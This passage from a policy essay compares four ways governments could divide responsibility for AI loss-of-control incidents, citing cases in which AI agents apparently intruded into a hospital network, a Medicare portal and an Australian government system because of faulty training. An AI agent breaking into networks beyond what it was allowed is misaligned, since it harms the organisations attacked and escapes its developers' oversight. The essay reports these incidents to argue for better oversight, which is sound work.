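The Justice Department set up a task force in November to keep American AI from being "manipulated by bad actors", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That purpose would cover a criminal who takes over an AI agent, but it might not cover an agent that enters a hospital network because of faulty training.

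After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack, but only if the developer had noticed the intrusion and told the government. With a delay like the one in Australia, China might have almost three months to decide for itself whether the intrusion was an attack.

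### Four ways to divide the work

Governments could assign responsibility for loss of AI control to a safety regulator, a security agency, one body that does both jobs, or two bodies with rules on which leads. No country has used any of these arrangements for AI long enough to show how well it works.

A safety regulator has the strongest claim to responsibility for addressing the causes of a loss of control. A lasting fix usually requires changing how a developer trains, tests and monitors its models, and a regulator with authority over developers could require changes before anything goes wrong. It could also collect reports of near misses from every company and publish the lessons. In the Medicare portal case, it would have had reason to ask where else OpenAI's agents might behave the same way, which mattered more than the damage to one old website. But agents can do a lot of harm overnight,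 and few regulators have staff who watch computer networks around the clock. A hospital under attack would also be unlikely to call an AI regulator, because it would not know that the intruder was an AI agent.

A security agency can start work before it knows whether a person or an AI is behind an intrusion. It has staff on duty at all hours, and its intelligence may help it rule out a foreign government. The Australian Signals Directorate already includes "unintended actions of AI agents" among new threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. But a security agency may consider the job finished once the intruder is out and the weakness is repaired, even if the developer is still training models in the same way. It may also classify what it learns, so that other developers never hear of a fault their own models share. If its legal mandate covers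 only deliberate opponents, it may be unable to act at all.

Putting both jobs in one body would remove the handover that took Services Australia nine days. Companies and victims would have one place to report, and experts on model behaviour would work beside experts on networks. A shared manager could decide whether to publish a weakness or keep it secret, as in countries with a single nuclear regulator. The main objection is that developers may be less frank with a body that can also punish them. CAISSI's troubles show another risk. If a country relies on one small organisation, losing its director or its independence could weaken both kinds of work.

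With two bodies and a named lead, each profession keeps its own specialists, and the law settles in advance disputes like the one between the FBI and the NTSB over TWA Flight 800. This arrangement also suits the hybrid view of loss of control. The drawback is that information has to pass from one organisation to the other, and the lead can do little until it arrives. Australia already had a National Cyber Security Coordinator, but she did not learn of the portal breach until 19 September.

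Having two bodies, with one named as lead, seems the best choice for a country that can staff both, provided that every report goes to both at once. The security agency could lead the response until the AI agent is contained, and the safety regulator could lead the investigation into the cause from the start. If investigators found that a person had directed the agent, the police would take over the investigation. A smaller country might do better with one body, because it may not have enough experts for two.

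In the hospital example, staff would send their report on 2 March. The security agency would help them remove the intruder and would pass details of the attack to AI developers. One developer might then recognise the agent as its own, days before 10 March. The regulator could order that developer to suspend similar tests until it had found the cause. Repairs erased evidence at OpenAI in July, so the regulator would also need the power to make the developer preserve its records.
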